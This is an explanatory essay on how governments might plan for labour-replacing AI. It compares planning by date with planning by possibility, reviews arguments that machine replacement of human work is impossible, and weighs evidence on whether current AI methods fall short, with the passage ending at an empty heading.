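# Timelines and possibility in planning for labour-replacing AI

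## What is the difference between asking when and asking whether?

Labour-replacing AI is artificial intelligence, with robots where the work is physical, that can do nearly all paid human work at or below the cost of a human worker. Nobody has built it, and people who study the subject disagree about whether anyone will. Governments still have to take some view, because most working-age adults live on wages and many treasuries depend on taxing those wages. Planners tend either to plan by date, choosing policy according to when they expect such AI to arrive, or to plan by possibility, choosing policy according to whether it is a credible prospect, without fixing a date.

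Suppose a finance ministry must decide whether to start building a system now that could pay every household if wages collapsed. It would need a register of everyone entitled to payment, a way to send them money, a statute setting the amounts, and revenue that does not come from wages. Revenue is a serious obstacle, because RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* puts taxes on labour at about two-thirds of US federal revenue, and a wage collapse would shrink the ministry's income just as its payments had to grow. But building the system is a much smaller commitment than using it. India can already send cash to its citizens digitally, according to Mint's *Safety net cue*, but even ₹1,000 a month for every adult below the income-tax level would cost more than ₹11 trillion a year.

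Suppose the payment system takes six years to build. A planner who asks when wages will collapse works from the best forecast of the date. If the forecast is 2050, she starts work in the early 2040s and spends the money on something else until then. If it is 2032, she starts at once, in 2026, and accepts a cruder system because she has no years to spare. This approach is economical, but any error in the forecast carries over into the plan. If a ministry planned for 2050 and wages collapsed in 2035, it would have no way to pay households.

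A planner by possibility asks whether a wage collapse is likely enough to insure against, not when it will happen. If it is likely enough, she starts a small programme that can grow. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, recommend almost exactly this. They would set up a universal basic income now, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, but keep it modest because existing benefits reach the needy more efficiently. (At the time they wrote, $1,000 a month for every American would have used up nearly all federal revenue.) They would then index the payment to the part of national income that does not come from labour, so that it rose automatically as machines took over more of production. The formula works whether that happens in 2032 or 2070. The difficulty with planning by possibility is that a great many disasters are possible, and a ministry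 cannot work out how much to spend on any of them just from knowing that it could happen.

The choice is still under debate. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* compares twenty-four labour, welfare and tax measures and favours a phased plan built on a negative income tax, under which the state tops up low incomes. Fortune (2026) reports that the economist Ioana Marinescu thinks a basic income could be pragmatic because nobody knows how many people AI will put out of work, or for how long.

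### What is supposed to arrive

Much of the forecasting literature is about artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than labour-replacing AI. AGI broadly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary a good deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, collects several. OpenAI's charter sets the bar at most economically valuable work. Some forecasters set it higher, at AI that equals the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another group of researchers scores systems against a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, and on that scale GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, reached 57 per cent. The AI Now Institute, citing press reports, notes that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft uses a financial definition, which treats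 AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

A single document can define the same term inconsistently. Sarma and colleagues describe "high-level machine intelligence", the target of several expert surveys, in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task and in another as machines that do most professions as well as a typical human. (Language models drafted most of their text, which the researchers then checked.) A forecast for "most professions" could reasonably be many years earlier than one for "every task".

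Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It need not match people at every task, so AI that automated scientific research might qualify even if most people kept their jobs. AGI confined to computers would leave roofing and nursing to humans until robots could do that work. Of these three kinds of AI, only labour-replacing AI would by definition let employers do without nearly everyone they pay, which is the situation the finance ministry has in mind.

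Sarma and colleagues report that participants in wargames held in 2024 proposed very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

A date must also refer to a specific event. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Capability begins when a system with the relevant ability first exists, probably inside the company that made it. Deployment comes when firms and public bodies build that ability into widely used products and everyday work. Social transformation starts when the effects on productivity, employment or national security become large enough to measure.

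Years can pass between these stages. American factories began to adopt electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, although trying a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising a firm's work around one. Sarma and colleagues add that very capable AI might speed up its own adoption, so a planner should not assume that past delays will recur.

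Computer scientists mostly forecast capability, while economists mostly forecast transformation, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right. The finance ministry needs a forecast of transformation, because households need the payments when wages fall. A planner who plans by date and treats the researcher's year as the year of the wage collapse has made a mistake, even if the researcher's forecast is accurate.

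### Timelines and the chance of "never"

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which a stated capability arrives. Forecasters often publish only the median, the year by which they think there is a 50 per cent chance that the capability will have arrived. The median is easy to misread when the distribution also leaves some probability that the capability never arrives.

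Take two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, who give these probabilities for the arrival of labour-replacing AI:

| Period of arrival | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 12% | 4% |
| 2031–2035 | 18% | 6% |
| 2036–2045 | 15% | 5% |
| 2046–2100 | 15% | 5% |
| Never | 40% | 80% |

Anna's running total reaches 45 per cent in 2045. Her median is the year it passes 50 per cent, which is around 2064 if she spreads her last 15 points evenly. Ben's total stops at 20 per cent, so he has no median year. He thinks the event will probably never happen.

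The conditional median is the middle year among the cases in which the event happens. Anna gives labour-replacing AI a 60 per cent chance of arriving in total, and a 30 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2035. Ben gives it 20 per cent in total, and 10 per cent by the end of 2035. Both can truthfully report a conditional median of 2035, because each places half of their total probability by then. A ministry that saw only "median 2035" from each would think they agreed, and might well think both considered arrival by 2035 more likely than not.

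A forecaster's estimate can span a very wide range of dates. In an interview summarised by Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI but does not rule out its arrival within nine months. He also warns that wide uncertainty does not justify picking whichever date suits one best.

The two ways of planning overlap in the bottom row of the table, because a full timeline already includes a probability that answers the question of whether. A planner who uses only the median discards that probability.

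### Four meanings of "possible"

Planners who ask whether labour-replacing AI is possible also face an ambiguity, because people who argue about this may be making any of four claims.

Something is **possible in principle** if no law of physics, logic or computation rules it out. Korinek and Juelfs make this kind of claim when they write that they know of no physical or economic law that would keep machines from surpassing human intelligence and dexterity. The claim is weak because it could be true even if nobody ever builds such machines.

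**Reachable by current methods** means reachable with large neural networks trained on data and by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), including the improvements researchers are now making to them. Leicht reports in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that many researchers think the architectures and algorithms needed for AGI already exist and need only a few years of iteration. He says the pieces are "in principle" in place, which is confusing because this claim is much stronger than saying that no law of nature forbids AGI.

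Labour-replacing AI could be possible in the sense that it is **reachable by any method within the period a government plans for**. A researcher might discover a new method next year, or nobody might for two centuries. Whether the AI is possible in this sense depends partly on the government, since a department with a five-year budget and a pension authority looking fifty years ahead plan for different periods. Planning by possibility therefore still requires a time horizon, though not a date, because no ministry would set money aside for something that might first happen in the year 2500.

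**Cheap enough and permitted, so that employers use it.** Korinek and Juelfs show with a little algebra why this is a separate matter. Let F(ℓ, m) be the output an economy gets from an amount of labour ℓ and an amount of machines m. Machines can fully substitute for labour if, whatever ℓ and m are, some extra quantity of machines Δm makes up for having no workers:

F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m)

That condition does not include cost. The extra machines might be so expensive that employers would go on hiring people. For labour to become redundant in what Korinek and Juelfs call the strong sense, the machines must also cost less than keeping the workers alive. If one unit of machinery costs one unit of money to use, and c₀ is the subsistence cost of one unit of labour, the added condition is Δm < c₀ℓ. Most workers earn more than subsistence, so machines could undercut them at current wages well before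 meeting this condition.

The delay between the two conditions could be long. If the cost of a machine that replaces one worker halves every two years, as the cost of computing roughly has, a machine that starts at cost c takes 2 × log₂(c/c₀) years to fall to the subsistence cost c₀. Falling from $1 billion to $1,000 would take about 40 years. But the costs of robots and electricity may not fall the way the cost of computing has.

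Whether AI replaces a job depends on law and people's preferences as well as price. A legislature could reserve the work of judges for humans, and people might prefer a human priest. Korinek and Juelfs call jobs that survive on such preferences "nostalgic". They write that wages would stay above subsistence if enough of these jobs survived, but could still fall below it if too few did.

In Korinek and Juelfs's model, wages can fall below subsistence even when machines cannot do everything. They imagine an economy that needs one worker to switch the machines on each morning and has almost no use for anyone else. Labour is still essential there, but most people cannot live on what they earn. So even if the finance ministry proved that some human task can never be automated, it might still need the payment system.

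### A debate split between "soon" and "impossible"

In practice, people mix these claims together. In *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, writes that people in the policy debate use "artificial intelligence" to mean radically different things. Some expect AI that can do all human cognitive labour on its own, and expect it soon. Others say or imply that such AI is impossible, or refuse to take the idea seriously. Ball regards both groups as optimistic about the technology, but the second group expects "really good LLMs", meaning better versions of the large language models behind today's chatbots.

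Ball offers this as an observation from inside the policy world, not as a survey result. It does identify one way the argument goes wrong, which is to treat "soon" and "impossible" as the only two positions. Someone can also think that labour-replacing AI is possible but distant, or that it is possible and nobody can say when.

Ball belongs to neither group. He thinks someone may well build such systems, and guesses that this will happen between 2029 and 2035. But he thinks scaling alone will not turn current language models into them, because those models cannot pursue aims over long periods or learn continually from experience. Whether he also thinks current methods cannot produce such systems depends on how one classifies the missing abilities, since he expects language models to acquire at least one of them within a decade.

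Some sceptics move from one claim to another without saying so. Tech Policy Press, arguing that AGI is unlikely in the near term, cites a survey in which 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield it. The survey question was about method, so a conclusion about dates also requires the assumption that nobody will find a better method soon. A claim that AGI is impossible would need a different argument, since a respondent could doubt scaling and still be certain that machines will one day do all human work.

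Ball has since changed employers. OpenAI hired him in June 2026 (Dina, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, 2026), so he now has a commercial stake in how governments see the subject. In a lecture that October, he urged his audience to reject the idea that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force of society, an assumption he finds widespread in the industry (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). That assumption is stronger than any of the four claims above, and the finance ministry can build its payment system without believing it.

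## Could it be impossible in principle for machines to replace human labour?

If a law of physics, logic or computation ruled out labour-replacing AI, the finance ministry could be 100 per cent certain that it will never arrive, and would not need to spend money preparing for it. Korinek and Juelfs know of no such law, but some philosophers and cognitive scientists believe they have found one, or something nearly as strong, and have set out their arguments in enough detail for others to check.

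### Gödel's theorem and the mind

The oldest of these arguments comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, or axioms, with rules for deriving further statements from them. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. For each system he constructed a formula that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in this system". If the system proved the formula, it would contradict itself, so a consistent system cannot prove it. Since that is what the formula states, the formula is true.

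The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this result to argue that no machine can be a complete model of a mind:

1. A machine has a definite number of basic operations and built-in assumptions, so one could write them all down as the rules and axioms of a formal system.
2. Anything the machine can produce as true is therefore a theorem of that system.
3. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, the system has a Gödel formula, which the machine cannot produce as true.
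4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the formula is true.
5. So for every machine there is something that a mind can do and the machine cannot.

An engineer could add the missing formula to the machine as a new axiom. Lucas answers that the result is a different machine with its own Gödel formula, and that the same happens if the engineer builds in a routine that keeps adding such formulas forever. Alan Turing had already objected that people make mistakes too, and that a person who outwits one machine has not outwitted all of them. Lucas replies that he is asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, so even one trivial difference is enough.

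Most of the problems with the argument are in step 4. Gödel proved that the formula is true *if the system is consistent*, and a machine can derive that conditional statement as well as a person can. To do better than the machine, the person has to know that the machine is consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if people are machines, they cannot prove their own consistency either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas thinks they are fallible rather than inconsistent, because they drop a contradiction once they notice it, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. This describes careful people reasonably well, but Lucas accepts that it is an informal argument, so it lacks the certainty of Gödel's theorem.

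Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) lists what the Gödel argument has to assume. The ideal human never endorses a false statement of a certain type (roughly, one asserting that every whole number passes some mechanical check), can infer the Gödel formula from the soundness of the system, and is compared with one fixed machine, not one that engineers keep strengthening. Real people fail the first condition. It is also hard to see how anyone could inspect a neural network with billions of parameters and conclude that it is consistent.

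According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human is impossible even in principle. The argument is also named after the physicist Roger Penrose. However, Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, reads Penrose as thinking that human cognition may be computation in some sense, but not a kind that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could carry out. If so, engineers might one day build a device that uses the same physical process as the brain.

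### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the case from their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They are materialists and do not claim that intelligence involves anything outside physics. Their objection is that nobody can obtain the mathematics a machine mind would need. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the book's premises with page references, and in a slightly shortened form they run:

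1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system.
2. Such software requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
3. The human brain is a complex system.
4. No mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system well enough.
5. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean one that evolves, stays out of equilibrium, responds to its context and has no stable set of possible states. Such a system is also non-ergodic, which means that the average over one long history can differ from the average over all possible histories. They borrow an example from Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average wealth of all gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical gambler's wealth is multiplied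 by √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.949, each round, so it shrinks by about 5 per cent. After 100 rounds, gamblers who began with £100 have about £13,000 on average, while the median gambler has 52 pence.

A machine learning system is trained to reduce its errors on a set of examples. Learning theory guarantees few errors on later cases only if they come from the same probability distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep producing new kinds of situations.

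A model can still work without the guarantee. Motor insurers set workable premiums with no guarantee that next year's drivers will resemble last year's. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet it takes only two lines of arithmetic to model, so non-ergodicity alone does not put a process beyond mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple case does not generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but premise 4 then needs support from something other than non-ergodicity.

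Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, does not think Landgrebe and Smith's book proves impossibility in principle. The book states that complex systems fail the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", which leaves open types not yet invented. He also points out that a textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite as an authority on complex systems describes them as algorithmic.

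Premise 1 looks weaker still. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means reproducing its inner steps, from simulating it, which means getting the same outputs from the same inputs by any method. He thinks most AI researchers aim only to simulate. Fortnow, in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, attributes machine learning's success with complex systems to its use of probability, which suggests that a model can be useful without reproducing the process behind its data. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, themselves compare a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, and weather forecasts are useful enough for airlines to plan flights around them.

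The scope of the claim has also shifted. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) begins its four-step argument from the premise that there can be no mathematical models of the behaviour found in human dialogue. By 2026, Landgrebe and Smith describe large language models as computable partial models of complex systems, and deny only that anyone can model the whole. They add that simulating a brain in principle is compatible with their view, which is that no one could ever obtain the necessary models. So although they call AGI mathematically impossible, their argument concerns what any method could achieve, and does not show that such AI is impossible in principle in the sense used here.

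### Learning human behaviour from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that learning to behave like a human from data, though possible in principle, would take longer than the age of the universe. They grant that human thought is a form of computation. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any machine-learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. They reason that if the problem is too hard for her, it must be too hard for real engineers with messy data.

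Her data are pairs (s, b), each made up of a situation s and something a person might do in it, b. They come from a probability distribution D. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that picks human-like behaviour a little more often than blind guessing would:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s, and n is the amount of information needed to describe a situation. If 20 of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, guessing at random succeeds 2 per cent of the time, and A must beat that by a margin ε(n). The margin can be small, but it must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Dr. Ingenia's method need not work every time, and its probability of success may be similarly small.

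This is a very low bar, and van Rooij and colleagues claim that no practical method can clear it. In their terms the problem is intractable, because the time it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n. (A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a thousand steps when n is 10 and more than 10³⁰ when n is 100.)

The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to this problem would also give a fast solution to another problem, in this case Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists believe has none. In Perfect-vs-Chance, we are given samples, each a string of n bits with a one-bit label, and promised that either some short program predicts the label every time or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it on the samples and test the resulting program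 on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect short program would have to exist, and if her method kept failing, there would almost certainly be none. This would give her a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, so if no such solution exists, she cannot have a fast learning method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. Their proof relies on standard but unproven assumptions about computation, such as P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their answers can be checked quickly). It also relies on an assumption about the distribution of the data the system learns from. Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof fails because of this assumption.

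Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof D can be any distribution from which a fast program could draw samples. They therefore prove that no method can quickly learn every such distribution, which Guerzhoy says computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s. Human behaviour is one particular distribution, with a lot of structure. For example, a person playing chess nearly always makes legal moves.

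Guerzhoy tests the proof on a different task. If D stood for the photographs and labels in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, the same proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to label them. A neural network learned to do so in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Similarly, predicting how a protein folds is NP-hard in general (at least as hard as many problems believed to have no fast solution), but *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* notes that natural proteins form a small, regular subset, on which the AI system AlphaFold does well.

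Guerzhoy sees three obstacles to repairing the proof. Anyone attempting it would have to define human-like behaviour precisely enough to prove theorems about it. They would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in leanings that make some patterns much easier for a learning system to learn than others. Or they might look for a part of human behaviour that is impossible to learn, perhaps by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including those used to encrypt messages. But people have small working memories and do such calculations on paper. Learning may become easy if the data include what they write down, and the problem is hard but uninteresting if the data leave it out.

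Van Rooij had already come closest to an answer by saying publicly that the proof covers only distributions a fast program can sample. Guerzhoy replies that these still include a great deal of behaviour that no human would ever produce. He claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour to be unlearnable. His paper has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the proof.

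### The brain as a working example

The main argument that machines could replace human labour is that human brains and bodies are physical systems, and they already do all the work that people get paid for. So it is physically possible for some arrangement of matter to do that work.

Physicalism alone does not show that a computer could do human work, so physicalists usually add the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. David Deutsch, who proposed the principle, had a quantum computer in mind. By this principle, if the brain is a finite physical system, a computer can simulate it.

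Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is physical but dispute the rest of the argument. They correctly point out that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They also note that simulating a brain from the laws of physics would require the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles. That is a good reason not to simulate it particle by particle, but hardly anyone proposes to, and engineers built aircraft without modelling birds in full detail. They also say that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one brain's path through an unpredictable world and could not forecast that world. This limit might not matter to an employer, since a human employee also has one brain taking one path through an unpredictable world. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the brain responds adequately to situations it has not been prepared for. If it does this without a predictive model of the whole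 world, it is not obvious why a machine would need one.

Guerzhoy extends the argument to evolution, a physical process that produced creatures that use language. If producing them were intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. The argument has some force against anyone who thinks no physical process can produce human-level ability. It has less force against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution had billions of years and did not learn from samples of human behaviour.

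The example of the brain therefore supports only possibility in principle. On this point, van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". The sun proves that nuclear fusion is possible, but an energy ministry in 1930 could not have worked out from the sun how to build a reactor, what its electricity would cost or when it would be ready. Similarly, the existence of brains does not show that anyone can manufacture a substitute as cheaply as an employer can hire a worker.

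### What a job requires

All three impossibility arguments are about minds or humanlike behaviour, but employers mostly pay for results. Even if one of the arguments were sound, the ministry might still have to plan for machines that replace workers.

Lucas allows that engineers may one day build a machine to reproduce any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and to outdo people at it. He denies only that a single machine could reproduce every piece. But an economy could use separate machines for accounts, surgery and driving, and few jobs involve recognising the truth of one's own Gödel formula. Lucas even accepts that a sufficiently complicated artefact might acquire a mind of its own. He would then refuse to call it a machine, but it could still replace human workers.

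If someone repaired van Rooij and colleagues' claimed proof, it would apply to machines that learn from samples of human behaviour. It would not apply to a system that learns to write software by checking whether its programs run, because that system is solving a different problem and need not use humanlike methods. The repaired proof would matter more for jobs that partly involve predicting people, such as negotiating or teaching in a nursery.

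Landgrebe and Smith come closest to a claim about labour when they argue that a machine needs exact predictions to substitute for people at complex tasks in natural environments. Rapaport replies that people in those environments do not predict exactly either. For example, a self-driving car need not be perfectly safe to replace a driver; what matters to him is whether the total number of serious accidents falls. Landgrebe and Smith also concede that language models are very effective in software engineering when someone carefully reviews their output. On their view the reviewer keeps her job, but if one reviewer can check what ten programmers used to write, the other nine may lose theirs even without AGI.

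Landgrebe and Smith also say that machines will never have a will or consciousness, because nobody can model these mathematically. Even if they are right, a machine could still reconcile accounts or lay bricks without experiencing anything. Consciousness affects employment mainly where customers want the worker to have it. Someone might want a therapist who has felt grief, for example.

### Work that people keep for people

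The therapist's job would be what Korinek and Juelfs call a "nostalgic" job, one that a machine could do but that people choose to reserve for humans. The ministry cannot use a theorem about minds or computation to predict how many of these jobs there will be.

Some preferences of this kind are likely to last. People still pay to watch human grandmasters play chess, decades after computers became better at it, because they want to see humans compete. A congregation that believes only an ordained person can give a sacrament will not accept a machine that recites the words more clearly. Other preferences come from doubts about quality. A family may want a human carer for an elderly father because they expect a robot to drop him or miss the signs of a stroke. If robots turned out to be safer, many such families would change their minds, and others would do so when they saw the price. The remaining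 demand would be for human company, which is a smaller and more expensive service than care as a whole.

Law can reserve a job for humans regardless of what customers want. A legislature might decide that only a human judge can send someone to prison, reasoning that citizens are entitled to judgment by a person who can be held accountable. Better software would not overturn such a rule, but a later legislature could repeal it, and the pressure to do so would grow with the gap in cost between human judges and machines.

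The effect of such a law also depends on what it reserves for humans. If a statute requires a human judge to sign each judgment but lets a machine read the evidence and write the draft, one judge could perhaps handle the cases that now occupy ten, so most judges' posts could disappear even though the role was still reserved for humans. A rule that every care home must employ one human carer for every five residents would also protect the number of jobs, though someone would have to pay for them.

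## Could current AI methods stop short of replacing human labour?

Machines that do nearly all human work may be possible in principle but out of reach of today's methods. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community, and 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (quoted in Salvaggio, 2025, *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*).

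The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research, and roughly a fifth of all respondents were students. Just over half were in North America. A panel of 24 researchers prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and published it in March 2025, so the survey answers predate the 2026 results below.

The 76 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and about 55 per cent answered those on reasoning, while 31 per cent answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If 55 per cent also answered the questions on AGI, about 200 people expressed doubt. The phrase "scaling up" is also ambiguous. The news site TechSpot took it to mean adding computing power and data to existing models. But companies keep changing how they train their models, and someone who doubted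 that a bigger chatbot would become AGI might have thought a better-trained one more likely to. Current methods, in the sense used here, include such improvements, so the survey question was narrower than the one a planner needs answered.

Sarma and colleagues call this arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. They divide it into whether more computing power and data will keep improving models as they have so far, and whether those improvements, if they continue, will ever add up to general intelligence. Optimists note that the gains have followed a regular pattern over several orders of magnitude, and see no reason for it to break at any particular size. Some pessimists think a few well-chosen innovations would be enough, while others think current systems lack something fundamental. Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion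 or more, and from whether the resulting models can handle tasks that are truly new to them.

### Learning on the job

A language model normally stops learning when its training ends, whereas a bookkeeper keeps learning on the job, and after six months at a firm knows which suppliers send their invoices late and which manager forgets to sign things. Developers can give a model a kind of memory by saving notes and including them each time someone uses it. Dean Ball, in *How I Approach AI Policy*, calls this primitive, because people store facts about their past work and also draw lessons from it that make them better at the next job.

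The closest thing to a test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* explains that the two earlier versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, measured "passive fluid intelligence", whereas the third requires an agent to adapt to a new environment as it plays. People can solve all the games. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by 3 September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent, in a run that cost $26,000.

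Much of the earlier failure seems to have come from forgetting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when engineers let it keep its previous reasoning and compress older material to fit into its working text. With these two settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up. GPT-6 Astra's score also depends on the set-up. EconoTimes (2026) reports that it reached 99.9 per cent when ARC Prize used an adapter for OpenAI's own features instead of its standard set-up. In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep.

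For tasks that last hours, good notes can do much of what people thought required real learning, so the objection is weaker than it was in 2025. But a job lasts for years, and each time a model compresses its history, it may lose something that matters later. A company could retrain its model every month on records of the work, which would count as learning by current methods. Nobody can tell from a score on puzzle games whether a model that learned this way would be better at the job in its sixth month than in its first.

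### Models of the world

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong kind of system. They learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. As Sarma and colleagues summarise his view, such systems cannot reach human-level intelligence because they have no model of how the world behaves, no grounding in the senses and no capacity to plan. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, would learn from observation and make abstract predictions. For example, it might predict that a dropped glass will break without predicting where each piece will land.

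AAAI's chapter on embodied AI gives a related reason for doubt. A system that only reads text or watches video typically learns which things occur together, not which cause which. It might learn that umbrellas and wet pavements go together, whereas a system that can act could open an umbrella on a sunny day and see that the pavement stays dry. But the chapter also says that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes.

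Those who think current methods will be enough reply that a system may have to build some model of the world to predict text about it well. The 2026 results give them some support, because GPT-6 Astra probably could not have scored 62.7 per cent on games it had never seen without working out, in some form, what its actions would do. This makes it harder to argue that language models cannot plan at all. But the puzzle games have a few objects on a flat grid, so they do not test LeCun's claim about the physical world. Testing that claim would require tasks in places such as a kitchen with wet floors, hot pans and children.

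### Problems unlike the training data

Sceptics suspect that language models, like a student who has memorised a thousand past exam papers, may do very well on tests and badly at work. Test questions leak into training data, so a high score can partly reflect memory. Sarma and colleagues report that models fail on tasks unlike their training data and reason inconsistently over several steps, though researchers dispute how serious these failures are and whether more scaling would fix them.

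Unsolved mathematical problems avoid the problem of leaked answers, because nobody has published solutions to them. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for decades. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The best model's score in July 2025 was about 5 per cent, but the two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected and shortened it in between. Solving problems that mathematicians had not solved is hard to reconcile with the argument, made in 2025, that these models only repeat what they have read.

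Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can often check it. Most paid work is not like that. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4. On tasks within the model's range, the consultants did more and better work. On tasks outside it, they did much worse than colleagues without the model, and they could not easily see where the boundary lay. The researchers called this a "jagged technological frontier". The frontier may still be jagged, although models have improved greatly since. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, judged a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, to be more intelligent but worse in many of the ways that make a model useful. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of economically valuable tasks, which would be better evidence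 about jobs than any puzzle results.

### The supply of human text

Language models have learned mainly from text written by people, and the supply of that text is limited. Sarma and colleagues cite one estimate that developers will use up the high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032.

Running out of text would matter because of how models improve. Researchers have found that each doubling of data or computing power reduces a model's prediction error by a roughly constant fraction. Suppose a doubling of data reduces the error by 5 per cent. Ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much text, would reduce it by about 40 per cent, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. But if there is only enough unused text for two more doublings, the remaining gain is less than 10 per cent, however many data centres a company builds.

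Developers have responded by making their own data. A model can attempt a programming problem many times, run each attempt, and learn from the ones that work. It can do the same with mathematics if a computer checks the proofs. Nobody has to write anything new, so the supply of practice problems is limited mostly by computing power. This helps explain why models kept improving in 2026, the earliest year the text was expected to run out.

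The method is much harder to use where no computer can mark the answer. A nursery teacher may not know for weeks whether she handled a quarrel between two children well, and she could not let a model handle the same quarrel ten thousand times to see what works. Shortage of text has therefore not stopped progress, but it may have made progress more lopsided, with the fastest gains in work that is easy to check. Outsiders may soon find it easier to see how much is still coming from text itself. According to thezvi, OpenAI has released figures on how the perplexity of its basic models has changed over time. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.)

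### Reliability on long tasks

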